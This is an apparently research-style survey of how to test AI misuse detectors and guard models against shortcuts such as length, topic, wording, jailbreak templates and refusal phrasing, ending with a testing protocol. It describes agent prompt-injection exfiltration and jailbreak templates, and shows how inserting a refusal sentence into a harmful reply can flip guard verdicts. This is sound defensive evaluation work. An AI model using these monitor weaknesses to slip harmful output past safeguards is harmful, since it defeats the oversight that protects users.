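Companies also keep usage records that describe requests without including their text. Gateways that pass requests to different language models often log token counts and other details for billing. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) points out that turning off content logging may not hide a request's topic if the gateway chose the model based on the content. The study leaves out timing. A misuse detector trained on such logs could use both the token count and the choice of model, so comparing it with a baseline that uses only token counts would help separate their effects.

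Records of AI agents can be more detailed because they include which tools the agent used and in what order. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, May 2026) adapts methods from payment fraud detection to find attacks in agent sessions. An attack might get an agent to read a private file and then email it to an outsider. The detector computes a risk score after the agent proposes an action and before the agent carries it out.

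The detector uses 42 features in five groups. Some are counts or depend on counts, and others describe content or actions. The last column gives the AUROC for a detector trained on each group alone.

| Group (number of features) | Counts and related measures | Other inputs | AUROC alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (11) | Prompt length, token count | Suspicious words, conflicting instructions | 0.81 |
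| Session (8) | Retries, repetition, denied or failed actions, variety of tools | Untrusted content, changes of meaning between turns | 0.86 |
| Tool (6) | None | Proposed tool and whether it fits the task | 0.65 |
| Context (6) | None | Untrusted content, sensitive files | 0.67 |
| Trajectory (11) | Share of the last three turns with a risky tool, turns between reading a sensitive file and sending data out | Accumulated tool risk, new recipients and files | 0.91 |

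None of the features measures time, because the records contain the order of turns but no clock times. "Low-latency" in the title refers to the detector's speed, which is 4.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 43 for the baselines that use a language model.

The detector had an AUROC of 0.97 in the main test when it used all five feature groups. Yu and colleagues compared it with a keyword filter, a classifier that reads the current prompt and one that reads the last three turns. None of these baselines used only counts. The results for separate groups don't show how well counts alone would perform either, because the prompt and session groups mix counts with information about content.

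Accumulated tool risk could also be a proxy for the number of turns, as path length was in the jailbreak data, because a running total tends to grow as a session continues.

The way the researchers built the data makes a turn-count baseline particularly useful. They generated 12,000 sessions from templates, with four types of attack that last two, three, four and four turns. The test set has 2,400 sessions, half of them attacks, and the detector gives a score at about 6,000 points. If it scores each turn once and the four types are equally common, attacks average 3.25 turns and benign sessions only 1.75. If no benign session went past two turns, the turn number alone would have an AUROC of about 0.71. This is well below the detector's 0.97, but it could account for some of the detector's advantage over chance. Comparing attacks and benign sessions only at the same turn would remove this effect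 of turn number.

Usage records without content may not be enough to detect harmful requests. On similar data, *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) found metadata alone insufficient for detecting attacks and used the full content of tool calls instead. That result doesn't show how much counts contribute in Yu and colleagues' data, where the simulated attacks may be easier to recognise.

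The trajectory features have another advantage in these simulations because one of them nearly restates the label. Yu and colleagues label a session as an attack if it leads to a sensitive file being read and data being sent outside, or to unauthorised use of special privileges. The feature counts the turns between reading a sensitive file and sending data out. A provider can legitimately use it to block the final step, but a high score partly reflects how the researchers defined an attack.

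The random split makes this problem worse because sessions from the same templates can appear in both the training and test sets. Holding out one type of attack at a time would be equivalent to the medical test with new scenarios. A detector that had learned only the sequence of steps in the other three types would then do worse on the fourth, even if it scored nearly perfectly on the random split.

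## Detectors that pass a length check and still misread content

A detector that has learned the templates in its training data can pass every length and timing check, because harmful and harmless templates can be equally long. So can one that has learned which collection a prompt came from, which words usually appear in harmful requests, or what a refusal looks like. A control can expose one of these shortcuts by either changing the suspected clue or removing the harm, while keeping the other the same.

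### Scoring two harmless collections against each other

To test whether a detector responds to the collection a prompt came from, a researcher can arbitrarily label one of two harmless collections "positive" and compute the detector's AUROC. A detector that responds only to harm should score about 0.5. A score far from 0.5 in either direction means that the detector responds to something other than harm.

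In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran this test on two probes of Vicuna 7B, an open chat model. One probe used activations from an early layer and the other from a middle layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured how well each probe separated JailbreakBench's matched harmful and benign requests.

| AUROC | Early-layer probe | Middle-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful against benign, same benchmark | 0.643 | 0.933 |
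| Harmless against harmless, two collections | 0.866 | 0.792 |

The early-layer probe distinguishes the two harmless collections from each other better than it detects harm, and Alotaibi and Ahmed call it "substantially a topic detector". It also doesn't beat the length baseline, which scores 0.654 on the same benchmark using character count alone.

The middle-layer probe easily beats that baseline and detects harm in plain requests, but its scores also depend on the source of a prompt. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread, its AUROCs correspond to a gap of 2.1 standard deviations between harmful and benign requests and 1.15 between the harmless collections. With a gap of 1.15, a threshold that blocks 1% of one harmless collection would block about 12% of the other.

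The probe's actual threshold transferred about as badly. It blocked 1.8% of the general instructions used to set it, but 15% of prompts designed to test for excessive refusals and 26% of JailbreakBench's benign requests.

Some of this sensitivity may be reasonable. JailbreakBench's benign requests deliberately mention subjects such as fraud, so a good harm detector might score them a little higher than requests for recipes. Comparing several pairs of everyday collections would show how much of the effect is unrelated to sensitive subjects. The collections should be matched for length, or the test will mix the effect of length with the one it is meant to measure. Unlike holding out whole scenarios during training, this test needs no retraining, so a provider can run it on a finished product.

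### Harmless prompts in the wording of harmful ones

Wording can reveal the label even more directly than topic. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the training collections, but they recognised as harmful only between 0% and 43% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two harmful collections that were not used in training.

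These accuracies depend on a threshold chosen for the training data, so they don't show whether the probes could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. When Luo and colleagues tested their attention-based score on an outside collection, its AUROC, which measures ranking, fell from 0.985 to 0.850, while its F1 score at the original threshold fell from 0.925 to 0.559. Li's probes also still ranked outside prompts fairly well.

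A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was between 84% and 100% accurate on the training collections, so the labels can largely be predicted from wording alone.

To test whether the probes use this leak, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless, while preserving its grammar and length. A question about making a bomb became "How to make a bread". They then asked GPT-4o to paraphrase the harmless versions so that they no longer followed the original phrasing. These are the shares of prompts based on AdvBench that the probes correctly classified as harmless:

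| Model | Harmless, original phrasing | Harmless, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged most of the harmless prompts that kept the original phrasing, classifying only 8% to 37% of them correctly across all the collections in this test.

Length could still contribute to this result. The edited prompts are as long as the harmful originals, so a probe that relied on length would flag them too. Paraphrasing may also have changed their length as well as their phrasing. Paraphrases of a fixed length would separate the effects of length and phrasing. Some edited prompts may also read strangely, because the instructions encouraged GPT-4o to choose similar-sounding words, such as "book" for "bomb".

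Individual words also affected the probes' results. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection of questions that contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a Python process.

Wang and colleagues conclude that superficial pattern-learning is "inherent to the probing paradigm". As evidence that the models themselves understand harm, they cite three that classified prompts with at least 96.5% accuracy when asked directly. However, that test used the original collections rather than the edited prompts, and in the original collections the wording also indicates which prompts are harmful.

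The probes' training data also contained no edited prompts. RouteScan, which was trained on such prompts, separated them well from harmful ones, even in collections outside its training data. The failure may therefore come from the training data more than from probes as a method.

### Technical terms in harmless contexts

Adding hard negatives (harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones) to the training data may not be enough if a detector combines its scores in a way that lets a few words decide the result. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in streaming probes for chemical and biological weapons in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. Earlier probes had continued to raise false alarms even though their training data contained many harmless conversations about these subjects.

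Each exchange in the training data has one label, and exchanges in this field average about 3,000 tokens. The earlier probe averaged its scores over windows of 16 tokens and gave the highest-scoring windows most of the weight in training. A few technical terms could therefore largely determine how it classified a long exchange.

To measure the effect, He and colleagues combined 64 terms related to biological weapons with 12 innocent contexts, including crossword clues, translations and typo corrections. One language model wrote a prompt for each combination and another rated how suspicious each prompt was. The researchers kept the 448 prompts with the lowest rating. Every probe had a lower AUROC on this set than on the main biology tests. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier did too, so the weakness is not limited to probes.

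The proposed repair averages the eight highest window scores, so that an isolated term counts for less. During training it also penalises uneven scores within harmless conversations. The gain in AUROC over the earlier probe was larger on the keyword prompts than on the main tests: 1.53 points against 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.66 against 0.70 for Qwen3 8B. This is consistent with the new probe depending less on single terms.

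The repair does not solve the problem in long expert discussions, where technical terms appear throughout and many windows score highly. Most of the probes also flagged players asking for advice on a video game about spreading a disease. False alarms can still accumulate as a conversation gets longer.

### Jailbreak templates around harmless questions

A detector can also mistake a jailbreak's format for harm. For *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025), Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn built BELLS, a benchmark that varies harm and format separately. It has 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts, plus more than 5,000 versions of such prompts in jailbreak formats. They tested five specialised detectors, four of them open source, and several general models, which they asked to label each prompt as harmful or benign.

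| Share of prompts flagged | Harmful, in a jailbreak | Harmful, asked plainly | Harmless, asked plainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| LangKit | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| NeMo | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |

The paper's summary table swaps the headings of its first two columns, but the paper's results by type of harm show that the low figures belong to the plain questions. LLM Guard, for example, caught no plain questions in nine of the eleven categories.

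Three of the five specialised detectors missed more than three-quarters of the harmful questions when users asked them plainly. The complementary test puts the same templates around harmless questions. In that test, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard raised many false alarms and distinguished poorly between harmful and harmless content, which suggests that they were responding to the template.

The benchmark's overall score leaves out these wrapped harmless questions, because Mariaccia and colleagues consider it unclear how a detector should treat them. The score gives a quarter of its weight to each of the two detection rates and half to avoiding false alarms on plain harmless questions. A rule that flagged every jailbreak template and nothing else would score

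0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75

The rule scores higher than LLM Guard (0.700), LangKit (0.665) or Prompt Guard (0.646), even though it ignores the question inside the template. The template test has to be reported separately to expose this flaw.

Some of these products were designed to detect jailbreaks, so their poor results on plain questions are less surprising. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a real misuse filter has to handle both jailbreaks and plain questions. A provider whose model already refuses plain harmful questions might be satisfied with a template detector, but that detector would also block a novelist who asks for a story within a story. The tests date from early 2025, and newer versions may behave differently. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage, because it helped label the prompts.

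Encodings can create the same shortcut. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, their score separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. A statistic that measured only the variety of characters reached 0.997 or more. When they encoded both groups, the AUROC of their score fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, which shows that the earlier success came from the encoding. The score may still respond to harm in readable text, which this test can't rule out because the model may not have been able to read the encoded prompts.

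### A refusal inside a harmful reply

Guard models' tendency to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety may come from their training data. In one training set that *When Refusal Looks Safe* examined, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled "unharmful". In another, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful". A guard trained on such data may learn to classify a reply as safe from its refusal wording alone, although a reply can open with a refusal and then supply the forbidden content.

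In the control, called cue insertion, the researchers added a refusal sentence to 282 harmful replies without changing anything else, and counted how often a guard switched its verdict from harmful to harmless. They tried three refusal sentences and, for comparison, three ordinary sentences. Each figure below is the share of harmful replies for which at least one of the three sentences changed the verdict when placed at the beginning.

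| Guard model | Refusal sentences | Ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The ordinary sentences also lengthen the reply, so added length can't explain the difference. WildGuard initially flagged only 67.4% of the harmful replies correctly, so a refusal sentence reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. The two Nemotron guards were trained on a dataset with more varied safe replies, including explanations and offers of other help, and refusal sentences affected them little more than ordinary ones did. This is consistent with the shortcut coming from the training data, although the guards also differ in other ways.

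Five of the guards also classify whether a reply is a refusal. When the harm verdict flipped, the refusal verdict changed in only 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard, so misclassifying the whole reply as a refusal does not fully explain the flips.

The researchers propose repairing a guard by disabling components that contribute to the error. They kept the model's weights fixed and found these components using 300 examples of the error along with ordinary replies. Disabling between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components in each of seven guards reduced the average share of flipped verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4%, and changed the F1 score for recognising genuine refusals by at most 2.1 points.

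The repair also worked when the refusal came in the middle or at the end of a reply, except that GuardReasoner 1B made slightly more errors in one test. That model still changed its verdict on 11.7% of replies when the refusal came first. The main tests used the same three refusal sentences as the repair, so they provide less evidence about unfamiliar wording.

### Detecting harmful intent when the aim is to stop successful attacks

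A detector can respond to real harm in a request and still predict poorly which attacks will succeed. For example, Luo and colleagues' attention-based score ranked successful jailbreaks below failed ones, although prompt length explained only 4% of its variation.

To see what this would mean in practice, they set a threshold intended to block 5% of benign prompts and applied it to 100 harmful requests in jailbreak templates. The counts follow from their published rates:

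| | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 27 | 73 |
| Blocked | 4 | 31 |
| Let through | 23 | 42 |

The filter blocked 42.5% of the attacks that would have failed anyway, but only 14.8% of those that would have succeeded. It was still better than no filter, since it stopped four attacks that would have succeeded, about 2.6 times as many as random blocking would have stopped while blocking as many benign requests. But 35% of the attacks it let through produced harmful content, compared with 27% of all attacks without the filter.

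One likely reason is that the model refuses the requests that produce the strongest internal signals of harm. The attacks that succeed are then the ones that produce the weakest signals, so a score based on those signals will rank them low. Luo and colleagues hypothesise that the templates weaken the signals of harmful intent and separately change the process that determines whether the model complies.

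The control is to validate the detector against the outcome it is supposed to predict. This requires replies from the model it will protect, because the same attack can succeed on one model and fail on another. Scores from three models were each tested against the replies of all three. Of the nine combinations, six had AUROCs clearly below chance and none was clearly above it. The results for Mistral's replies were closest to chance, perhaps because Mistral complied with 68% of the harmful requests even without a template.

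The outcome labels are also uncertain. A second judge agreed with only 14 of the 27 success labels for attacks on Llama, although the score's AUROC was the same under both judges.

Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same internal features to predict attack success, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on the wrapped harmful requests. The features therefore contained information that predicted success before the model replied. Some of that information came from the templates, since a baseline that used the success rate of each template type scored about 0.77. The new classifier still reached 0.875 on template types that were not in its training data. On an outside collection of jailbreaks it scored 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only word frequencies.

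## Which control answers which question

The controls for length can disagree about the same detector, because they test different claims. A small invented dataset makes the differences easy to calculate. It has 200 harmful and 200 benign items, each either short or long:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 160 | 40 |
| Benign | 40 | 160 |

Detector A uses only length and flags every short item. Detector B flags 70% of the harmful items and 30% of the benign ones, at the same rates for short and long items.

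### Sorting the pairs by length

Both detectors give yes-or-no answers, so the AUROCs follow from their true and false positive rates:

AUROC of A = (1 + 0.80 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.80

AUROC of B = (1 + 0.70 − 0.30) / 2 = 0.70

A has the higher score even though it ignores content. Sorting the 40,000 pairs of one harmful and one benign item by length shows why:

| Kind of pair | Share of pairs | A | B | Best combination |
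|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful item short, benign item long | 64% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Same length | 32% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Harmful item long, benign item short | 4% | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.864 |

A's lead comes from the first row. A gives items of the same length the same score, so its AUROC is 0.50 within each length group, while B's stays at 0.70.

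The last column uses length and B's flag together. They divide the items into four groups:

| Group | Harmful | Benign | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, flagged by B | 112 | 12 | 90% |
| Short, not flagged | 48 | 28 | 63% |
| Long, flagged by B | 28 | 48 | 37% |
| Long, not flagged | 12 | 112 | 10% |

No ranking based on this information can beat one that puts the groups in order of their share of harmful items. That order places every short item above every long one and uses B's flag to rank items of the same length, which gives:

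AUROC = 0.64 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.70 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.864

B therefore adds 0.064 to the 0.80 from length alone. The whole gain, 0.32 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.064, comes from the same-length pairs, where B replaces random guessing.

### Three claims about a detector

A detector "beats the length baseline" if its AUROC is higher than that of length alone. B fails this test because its AUROC is 0.70 and length's is 0.80. A detector "works at equal length" if it separates harmful from benign items of the same length, which B does. A detector "adds to length" if the two together do better than length alone, which B also does.

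B fails the first test but is still useful, because counting tokens takes almost no compute and a provider can use length and B together. A provider that flags only the short items that B also flags catches 56% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 6% of the benign ones. With length alone, it could reach that 6% only by flagging short items at random, which would catch 24% of the harmful ones.

A detector can also outperform a length baseline without using any content. Suppose the baseline uses only whether an item is short or long, while the detector uses the exact token count. If the harmful items are also the shorter ones within both the short and long groups, the detector will score higher.

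The other two claims are closely related but differ in size. If the split were 190 to 10 instead of 160 to 40, length alone would score 0.95. B would still score 0.70 on pairs of equal length, but only 9.5% of pairs would be like that, so adding B would raise the score by just 0.019. A small gain over a strong baseline can therefore come from a detector that works quite well at equal length.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they predict a disease from brain scans. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, compared several controls on simulated data where they knew the right answer. They concluded that measuring how well the confound alone predicts the outcome does not reliably show whether the scans contain information beyond the confound.

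### What each control tests

These are the results of each control on the 400 items:

| Control | Claim it tests | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-only or timing-only baseline | Beats length or timing | 0.80, a tie | 0.70, loses to 0.80 |
| Length matching | Works at equal length | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Length-stratified permutation | Works at equal length, beyond chance | p = 1 | 0.70, against 0.572 for shuffled labels |
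| Residualisation | Score still ranks items after subtracting what length predicts | 0.50 | 0.574 |
| Truncation | Works on texts cut to equal length | 0.50 | Needs new scores |
| Nested models | Adds to length | Adds nothing | Adds 0.064 |

The timing-only baseline uses response time instead of length. Truncation changes the detector's input, so the researcher has to rerun B on the shortened texts.

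**Stratified permutation** shuffles labels within each length group. B's AUROC averages 0.572 under this shuffling, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so its real AUROC of 0.70 is far above what chance would produce. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the test is valid because items with the same value of the confound form a subpopulation. If score and label are unrelated within that subpopulation, shuffling the labels produces datasets as likely as the original.

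*The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proposes a version without bins for lengths that rarely repeat. This version favours shuffles that preserve the relationship with the confound. The researcher must first estimate that relationship, and errors in the estimate can produce false alarms.

*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (Spisak, 2021) describes two tests. The full confounder test checks whether the confound could explain all of a model's performance, which the stratified permutation test also checks. The partial confounder test checks whether predictions vary with the confound among items with the same label. A fails both tests, while B passes both because it flags 70% of harmful items at either length.

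A detector can also pass the full test and fail the partial one. Spisak found this in a model that predicted autism from brain scans with an AUROC of 0.71. Its predictions varied with how much people moved in the scanner, but movement did not explain all of its performance. A misuse detector with that pattern would use information besides length but still make different errors on short and long texts.

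Residualisation gives B an AUROC of 0.574, which badly understates its performance at equal length, as in the earlier example of a probe that worked equally well on long and short replies. B flags 62% of the short items and 38% of the long ones, so subtracting those averages leaves a flagged short item with a score of 0.38 and a flagged long item with 0.62. The long item now ranks higher, although flagged short items are much more likely to be harmful.

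The residuals also reveal the length they were supposed to remove:

| | Flagged by B | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| Long | 0.62 | −0.38 |

Each group has its own value, so a decision tree trained on the residuals could recover both the length and the flag and score 0.864. *Confound-leakage* warns that this can happen when researchers remove a confound from the inputs and then train a nonlinear model. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes a probable case. The researchers expected their model to predict cognitive test scores less well after they removed age, sex and education, but it did slightly better. They concluded that the removal had leaked information about those variables into the predictions.

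**Nested models.** Two models are nested when one has all the inputs of the other plus at least one more. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, explain that the way to measure what a new input adds is to compare a model using the old inputs with one using the old inputs plus the new one. Comparing the old inputs with the new one alone doesn't measure added value.

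*Radiomics side experiments and DAFIT approach in identifying pulmonary hypertension* fits three logistic regressions on held-out medical data: one with the confound, one with the model's predictions and one with both. It then compares how much of the deviance, a measure of prediction error, each explains. On the invented items, length explains 27.8% of the deviance, B explains 11.9% and the two together explain 35.5%. By subtraction, only B explains 7.7 percentage points, only length explains 23.6, and either explains the remaining 4.2.

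### The assumptions behind the controls

Matching and stratified permutation require harmful and benign items that overlap in length. They would be useless if every harmful item were short and every benign one long, as they would be for the complete jailbreak conversations. A nested model could still produce a result, but that result would depend entirely on the assumed shape of the length effect.

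Chyzhyk and colleagues select test sets in which the confound no longer predicts the outcome, and train on everyone else. If the confound and outcome are closely related in the full data, this procedure may choose nearly the same people for every test set. To check for this, they measured how much the test sets overlapped and found 27% to 36%, compared with the 20% expected by chance. A researcher who repeatedly draws length-matched samples can use the same check.

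Residualisation and nested models both need a correctly specified model of how length affects the score or the label. In Spisak's autism example, movement accounted for 11.1% of the variation in the original predictions. After a standard regression meant to remove its effect from the scan features, movement accounted for 35.9%, in the opposite direction, and the model lost almost all its ability to predict autism. Another correction method worked well on the same data, so researchers should test whether an adjustment has succeeded.

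Length may also change what a flag means. A detector could behave like B on short items but have its two rates reversed on long ones. Its AUROC would then be 0.70 on short items, 0.30 on long ones and 0.50 overall. A regression would show no benefit from the flag if it gave the flag the same weight at every length, but would reach 0.864 if the weight could vary with length. Researchers should therefore report the AUROC for each length group as well as the average.

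Matching the invented data one to one by length keeps 40 items of each kind and discards 240 of the 400. B's AUROC of 0.70 then has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.07. Calculating B's AUROC separately for the short and long items, then averaging the two, keeps every item and narrows the interval to about ±0.06.

Chaibub Neto handles several confounds at once by making a separate group for every combination of their values, so each added confound leaves fewer items in each group. Ten ranges of prompt length and ten of reply length would make 100 groups, with an average of four items in each. Many groups would contain only one label and contribute nothing.

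With a small dataset, a test can also miss a detector's dependence on length. In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 cases, the partial test almost always detected a confound that explained about 4% of the variation in predictions. With 100 cases, the confound had to explain about 12% for the test to detect it in 75% to 98% of trials. A nonsignificant result on 100 prompts is therefore weak evidence that length has no effect.

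### Paired confidence intervals

On the same 400 items, length alone has an AUROC of 0.80 and length plus B has an AUROC of 0.864. Another sample of 400 would give somewhat different AUROCs, but the two would tend to rise and fall together because both scores depend on length. A paired interval accounts for this.

One way to calculate it is with a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 200 harmful and 200 benign items at random from the dataset, allowing repeats.
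2. Compute both AUROCs on the items drawn.
3. Subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

A standard formula gives approximately the same interval. If the researcher fixed both rankings in advance, these are the results for the 0.064 gain:

| Items in the test set | Paired interval | Interval that ignores the pairing |
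|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.044 to 0.084 | 0.012 to 0.116 |
| 100 | 0.023 to 0.105 | −0.041 to 0.169 |

With 100 items, ignoring the pairing would make a real gain look like possible noise. Pairing helps less when two detectors make unrelated errors. The difference between A and B is 0.10 (interval 0.04 to 0.16) with or without pairing.

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, the companion study on refusals of encoded requests, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a paired bootstrap to compare the first and last of three released training stages of Tülu 3 on the same 200 requests. The refusal gap rose from 0.20 to 0.46 (interval for the increase, 0.14 to 0.38). For some other comparisons they had not kept the verdict for each request, so they had to report wider, unpaired intervals.

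Repeated prompts need care because two copies of a request provide less information than two different requests. Li and colleagues tested in 50 comparisons whether their probes were at most three points worse than a behavioural comparator. When they resampled individual rows, 14 comparisons counted as worse and 23 were inconclusive. When they kept all copies of a request together, 12 counted as worse and 25 were inconclusive.

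Researchers have disagreed about how to test a gain in AUROC between nested models. Vickers and colleagues simulated 500 patients and compared two methods. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether adding an input improves a regression's fit by more than chance. DeLong's test, as described in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, divides the difference between two AUROCs by its standard error. When the new input was useless, DeLong's test gave false alarms in less than 1% of trials, far below the intended 5%. It also missed many real improvements, detecting 36% of them in one setting, compared with 91% for the likelihood-ratio test.

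Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) replied in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* that the simulation had misused DeLong's test by fitting and testing the models on the same patients. The test is meant to compare two finished models on a separate test set, and when used that way its false alarm rate was close to 5%. The likelihood-ratio test gave false alarms about 10% of the time with 16 inputs and only 90 patients.

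The likelihood-ratio test checks whether a misuse detector contains any information beyond length. On the invented data, its statistic is 42.6, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. A paired interval on separate test data estimates how large the improvement is, which is usually what a provider needs to know.

### When adjusting for length removes evidence

Adjusting for length is appropriate only if length is not part of what the detector should measure. A causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effects, helps decide this. The same 160-to-40 split could fit three different diagrams.

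In the first diagram, the source of the data determines both the label and the length, because harmful prompts came from a collection of short questions and benign ones from a collection of long instructions. Length does not predict harm outside this dataset, so adjusting for it removes a distortion.

In the second causal diagram, the arrows start from the harmful content. A reply that explains a dangerous procedure needs many steps, which make it both harmful and long. Long items would be the harmful ones here, so the split would run the other way. Adjusting for length is then over-control, meaning that it removes real evidence of the content the detector is supposed to find.

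Suppose every step takes 50 words and a reply counts as harmful if it has at least six steps. A detector that correctly counts the steps has a perfect AUROC. But length predicts its score exactly, so every residual is zero and the residualised AUROC is 0.50. Matching replies by length fails too, because no safe reply is as long as a harmful one. The researcher would need new examples in which length and content vary separately, such as long safe replies and short harmful ones.

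Chyzhyk and colleagues found a similar loss in real data when they predicted people's ages from 9,302 brain scans. Older people tend to move more in the scanner, so movement partly predicts age. After the researchers subtracted the part of the scans that movement predicted, the model's average error was 8.23 years, worse than the 7.12 years it achieved with shuffled ages. When they instead left the scans unchanged and tested on people whose movement was unrelated to their age, the error was 5.08 years, compared with 7.26 for shuffled ages. The subtraction had removed useful information about age from the scans.

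In the third diagram, an arrow runs from the harmful request to refusal, and another from refusal to a short reply. Keeping only the long replies now selects the requests that the model answered. In this invented example, the detector flags requests that contain alarming words, and the model tends to refuse harmful requests that contain them:

| | With alarming words | Answered | Without alarming words | Answered |
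|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 80 | 8 | 20 | 18 |
| Benign requests | 20 | 18 | 80 | 80 |

The detector has an AUROC of 0.80 on all 200 requests. Among the answered requests, its AUROC falls to 0.56, and it flags 8 of 26 harmful requests and 18 of 98 benign ones. The AUROC falls because keeping only answered requests removes most of the harmful ones the detector could recognise.

Selecting on a consequence can create a relationship that doesn't exist in the wider population. Chyzhyk and colleagues give the example of patients admitted to hospital for either of two diseases. Among them, patients with one disease are less likely to have the other, although neither disease protects against the other. A similar selection probably explains why Luo and colleagues' detector gave successful jailbreaks low scores.

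This selection is still right if the provider wants to find harmful requests that the model answered. But it is a mistake to report 0.56 as the detector's performance on all harmful requests, or 0.80 as its performance on those the model answered.

All three diagrams are compatible with the same counts, so the counts alone can't determine which is correct. The researcher has to use knowledge of how the examples were collected and why the model wrote more or less text, or run an experiment that sets the length, as Han did with investment warnings.

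### Reading content and helping in deployment

The scientific question is whether a detector uses content, and the operational question is whether it helps a provider. A detector can do either without the other.

Chyzhyk and colleagues illustrate the operational side with diseases that make patients move more in a scanner. If future patients will also move more, a diagnostic model that uses movement may be more accurate, and forcing it to ignore movement would be counterproductive. But if one hospital recruited most of the patients and used a different scanner, the model could learn to recognise the scanner, which would be useless elsewhere.

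Refusal length resembles the movement example, while a length difference caused by combining two prompt collections resembles the scanner example. Users can also change length deliberately, by writing shorter or longer prompts or by asking for a brief or long reply.

Suppose users learn to make every harmful item long, without affecting B's flags, while benign items stay the same:

| | Original AUROC | After harmful users change length |
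|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Detector B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Best original combination | 0.864 | 0.56 |

The combination was best on the original data, but it now does worse than B alone because it still ranks short items first. A provider might reasonably use the combination to choose which conversations to review today, while keeping B's score separate in case users adapt. Passing the partial confounder test on existing data doesn't guarantee that B will stay at 0.70.

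A detector that works at equal length could still be using topic, phrasing or some other shortcut, so its success doesn't settle what the model represents. For probes, researchers sometimes use a control task (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), in which they give each word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by memorising the labels, so if it does almost as well on the control task as on the real one, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence of what the model represents.

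Li and colleagues cite control tasks as a basis for one of their gates. To pass it, a probe must beat a classifier trained only on the model's input embeddings by at least 10 points. Those embeddings represent the words before the model has processed them together. Passing suggests that the probe uses something the model computed, though that might not be harm.

### A protocol for testing a new detector

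1. **Define the task.** Record whether the label is harmful request, refusal or harmful response, and when the detector has to give its score. A detector that must act before the reply begins shouldn't have to compete with a baseline that knows the reply's length.
2. **Check the data and labels.** Keep all copies of a request on the same side of the train-test split. Look for errors that imitate success or failure. Li and colleagues once loaded placeholder text by mistake, which allowed a perfect AUROC. In another test, they reversed a judge's scores and made a probe appear 0.818 better than the judge, when the real difference was 0.030.
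3. **Compare the lengths.** Count the harmful and benign examples in each length range, and write down the most likely reason for any difference. If the ranges barely overlap, collect more examples before adjusting anything.
4. **Run the length-only and timing-only baselines.** Use the same data split as for the detector, and allow for relationships that aren't a straight line.
5. **Test at equal length.** Report the AUROC in each length range with enough examples, then run the stratified permutation test. If length is a consequence of harm or refusal, treat the result as a narrower question and not as a corrected score.
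6. **Measure what the detector adds.** Fit one model with length and timing and another that also has the detector's score. Compare them on separate data with a paired interval, and report recall at a false positive rate that the provider could accept.
7. **Change the length.** Pad and shorten both harmful and benign examples without changing their meaning, then score them again at the original threshold.
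8. **Change the content.** Run the detector on harmless prompts that imitate the wording of harmful ones, on pairs of harmless collections, and on a source that played no part in training.
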